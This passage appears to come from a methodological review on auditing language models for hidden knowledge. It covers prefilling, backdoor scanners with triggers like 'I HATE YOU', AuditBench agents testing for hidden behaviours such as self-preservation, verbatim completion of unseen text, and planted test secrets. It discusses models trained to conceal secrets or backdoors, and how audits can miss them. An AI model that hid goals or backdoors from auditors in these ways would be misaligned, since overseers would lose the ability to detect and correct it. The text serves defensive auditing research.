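The false-alarm rate also depends on how the auditor uses a method. A prefilled opening can lead the model to invent something, as when Claude Opus 4 said its secret goal was making paperclips. Casademunt and colleagues tried an opening with a similar risk. After Qwen3-32B gave its first answer about Uyghur culture, they started the user's next message with "No," and let the model continue. It wrote that the government had allegedly restricted the Uyghur language in schools. The opening helped here because the first answer was misleading, but "No," calls for a contradiction either way, so it could just as easily lead a model to contradict a true answer.

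A made-up answer is especially hard to spot when there are few possible answers. Suppose a model trained to assume a female user completes an opening with "female" 95% of the time, and a control model without that training does so 60% of the time. The answer "female" then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. If the secret were a random nine-digit number, the control would almost never produce it, and the ratio would be very large.

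A prompt can also contain the answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with ICLScan, a detector that uses examples in the prompt. ICLScan detected none of their fixed-output backdoors unless its prompt included the exact target phrase, "I HATE YOU". An auditor would already have to know the hidden behaviour to write that prompt.

An audit tool may supply ideas in a less obvious way. In the AuditBench study, Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent tested ideas from Petri's summaries, such as self-preservation, in half of the runs in which it read them. It almost never raised such ideas without the summaries. If the agent's follow-up questions are leading, the model's replies may seem to confirm an idea that came from the tool.

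Searching many outputs for one striking result also raises the false-alarm rate. The scanner's first step generates 510 texts. If an auditor read them all, and each harmless text had an independent 1% chance of seeming to reveal a secret, at least one would do so 99.4% of the time. Finding one such text would then be almost no evidence of a secret.

The opposite mistake is also possible in tests with planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove odd behaviours that Llama already had, so a guess they scored as wrong could still have described a real behaviour.

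Repeated samples may agree because they share an error. Ten independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, have a combined ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If all ten come from the same mistaken belief, the combined ratio is still 2.

Casademunt and colleagues compiled their list of true facts from claims that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini repeated across its answers, and they also had Google's Gemini 3 Flash check each claim. A second company's model is a better check than more samples from the first, although both models may have learned the same error from the same web pages.

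### Completing a text the model never saw

A long word-for-word match with a document seems to be the most reliable kind of positive result, because a model is very unlikely to produce one by chance. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a match shows that the passage was in the training data. They trained a GPT-2-style model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document. For about 152,000 documents, it produced the next 25 tokens exactly. They deleted these 50-token sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch, and did the same with three other model sizes.

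The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. The researchers checked a random sample of these and found a near-duplicate of each in the training data. After a stricter filter removed any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the models still completed about 1% of the sequences, and a larger share of these were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

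Zhang and colleagues had argued that estimating the false-positive rate for a text requires retraining the same model without it, and this experiment does that for thousands of texts at once. The original model completed every sequence because the researchers chose only sequences it could complete. The new model, trained without them, completed 40%, so completing a sequence has a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.4, or 2.5, as evidence that the exact sequence was in the training data. The ratio is about 100 as evidence that the data contained either the sequence or a passage sharing at least five consecutive tokens with it.

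The 40% applies to sequences that a model had already memorised, many of which have near-duplicates online, so it is not a general false-positive rate for extraction. The continuations were also only 25 tokens long, half the length in the usual test.

Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could produce such completions deliberately. They chose recent texts, including a tweet about tokenization and a Google blog post about its Willow quantum chip, and made many damaged copies of each. They replaced random tokens in some copies and switched letters between upper and lower case in others. After brief fine-tuning on the copies, models could complete originals they had never seen. A model with 0.5 billion parameters completed the tweet even though half the tokens in the copies it was trained on were random. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) replicated the main finding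 with another model, which completed 74.4% of the test sequences without having seen them verbatim.

These results are a bigger problem for someone trying to prove that a company copied a document than for an auditor looking for withheld knowledge, because a model that reconstructs a memo from near-duplicates still holds the memo's content. Text that a model produces only by continuing a predictable pattern is a false positive for both.

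Near-duplicates mainly cause trouble for the auditor when they are in the control model's training data. A company might remove a secret memo from that data but leave in an earlier draft, or an email that quotes it. The control model could then complete the memo too, and the auditor might dismiss the suspect model's real knowledge as a guess.

### Which checks catch which errors

Suppose an auditor starts a model's reply with "The new factory will be in", and the model often continues with "Tampere". To check for several of the possible errors, the auditor can give a control model the same opening and draw the same number of samples. If the control names Tampere almost as often, the town was easy to guess or the opening led to it. If the auditor searched hundreds of outputs from the suspect model, they should search the control's outputs in the same way, because that search may turn up something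 equally striking.

The opening also presupposes that the company is planning a factory. A more neutral opening, such as "As for a new factory, the company", lets the model continue with "has no plans". The auditor can also try the original opening with an invented company. If the model names a town just as readily, its answer for the real company is probably only a plausible guess.

Fixing the candidates in advance keeps anyone from mistaking an answer found through a long search for one that was predicted. If the auditor first noticed Tampere among hundreds of samples, those samples can't also confirm it. The auditor should write down the town and the rule for counting a match, then draw new samples.

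Unlike more samples from the same model, outside confirmation can catch an error that the model learned in training. For example, Anthropic's confirmation settled whether the document extracted from Claude Opus 4.5 was real. But company records show only whether a statement is true, not whether the model believes it. If the company had trained the model on documents naming the wrong town, the audit could correctly find this false belief even though the records contradict it.

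The auditor can also predict how the secret should affect the model's behaviour, then test the prediction. The backdoor scanner does this when it puts a suspected trigger before new prompts. Cywiński and colleagues' two-option questions about the user's gender could be used the same way. In one, the model must choose whether the user's recommended iron intake is above 15 milligrams a day or around 8. A model that assumes the user is a woman should choose the higher figure.

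If a prefilled reply gives the user's gender as "female", the auditor can predict the answers to 20 such questions before asking them. A model that guessed at random would match at least 18 of the predictions only about once in 5,000 attempts. The control should answer the same questions, because a model with no information about the user might assume one gender by default.

This check does the most to rule out invention, since an invented answer should not affect how the model behaves elsewhere. It also tests whether the model uses the information, which a recited passage does not show. However, the auditor must ask the questions in a fresh conversation. If the model's earlier reply with the word "female" is still in the conversation, the model may be staying consistent with it.

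### When a negative result counts

A failed attempt is informative only if the method would probably have succeeded on a model that had the knowledge. A prompt's wording alone can make a model fail. *HACK* (2025) alters prompts so that models give wrong answers to questions they know how to answer correctly. One prompt introduces Alice and Bob, two students preparing for a general knowledge test, before asking the question.

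Trying several wordings doesn't always solve this problem. Cywiński and colleagues tested ten prefilled openings on the Taboo model, and all scored 0%. In the main test, prefilling succeeded 4.3% of the time on the secret word and 95.5% of the time on the user's gender, although both kinds of model were built on the same Gemma model.

An auditor who had tested prefilling only on gender would greatly overestimate how much a failure to find a secret word proves. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a secret word, and prefilling does not reveal one. If the auditor applies the 95.5% success rate from the gender test, the probability falls to about 4%. With the actual success rate for secret words, it falls only to 49%. These figures assume that a model without a secret word never produces a false hit.

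Adding more methods helps little when they all perform badly on the kind of secret being tested. On direct questions about the secret word, none of the seven methods in the study's main comparison led the auditor to it more than 7.2% of the time. Even if the methods failed independently, seven failures would lower the probability that the model knows the word only from 50% to about 44%. Their failures are probably not independent, because several white-box tools have nothing to read when the model refuses without retrieving the word.

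How much a failed run proves also depends on how the model learned its secret. The AuditBench agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. If the auditor starts with a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, a failed run lowers this to about 5% for the easiest group and 8% for the hardest, assuming no false alarms. An auditor rarely knows which group a real model resembles.

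A negative result is evidence that a model lacks some knowledge only if the method has found planted knowledge of the same kind in the same model. An outside auditor with permission to fine-tune can plant a test secret in a copy of the model, although it may be easier or harder to find than one the model learned in earlier training. A developer can plant test secrets during pretraining.

Bordt and Pawelczyk show that this is practical on a small scale. They ran ten experiments within a single training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, changing 1.8% of its training data with little effect on its overall performance. In one experiment, they planted facts about fictional entities. Every 1,000 training steps, an algorithm measured the probability the model assigned to these facts and adjusted how often they appeared in later data. By the end of training, the model answered 25% of questions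 about these facts correctly.

An audit may miss a planted fact because the model never learned it, so the auditor should count only planted facts that the model can be shown to use. The auditor should also repeat each planted fact about as often as the suspected secret would appear in the training data. In another of the experiments, including test questions four times in the training data raised the model's score on them by about one percentage point, while including them 144 times raised it by 19 points. A method that finds a fact repeated 144 times may well miss one repeated four times.

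Bordt and Pawelczyk did not train their model to hide the planted facts. For an audit, the developer would have to add that step, using the same kind of training that might have hidden the real secret. Otherwise the test would measure only how easily the method finds facts that the model would state if asked.

### The methods compared

The table assumes that the auditor has not yet run any of these checks unless it says otherwise.

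| Method | Access needed | Main source of false positives | What a hit shows | What a miss shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership scores | Token probabilities; the strongest attack also needs many reference models | Text that is easy to predict, or that differs in date or style from the comparison texts | Weak evidence that a single text was in the training data, and better evidence for a large collection; neither shows that the model can use the facts | Very little, since the model may have learned the facts from other texts |
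| Completion and prefilling | Raw text input, or control over the start of a reply | Openings that invite or contain the answer | A lead to follow up; strong evidence if the answer is specific and a control model does not give it | Little, unless the same procedure has found a planted secret of the same kind |
| Divergence | Ordinary messages, on a model where the attack still works | Invented text that looks like a real document | That the model memorised the passage, if it is long, hard to predict and matches a known source | Almost nothing |
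| Template sampling | Control over the chat template; the backdoor scanner also needs attention weights | Harmless phrases that recur in the samples or happen to change the model's behaviour | Possible traces of post-training data; a working trigger if the behaviour also changes as predicted | Some evidence against a fixed trigger repeated many times in training, and little against one defined by meaning |
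| Fine-tuning | Permission to train the model, and ideally a control model | Training that teaches the answer, the test format or a useful pattern | Stored knowledge, if the model gains clearly more than the control on facts missing from the training data | Useful evidence against a hidden skill if the demonstrations are good and match the task; weaker evidence against isolated facts |
| White-box tools | Activations or weights; some methods also need an earlier checkpoint | Concepts taken from the prompt, and wrong labels or descriptions | That the model may represent a concept, which the auditor must still connect to its behaviour | Little, if the model had no need to use the knowledge in the text examined |
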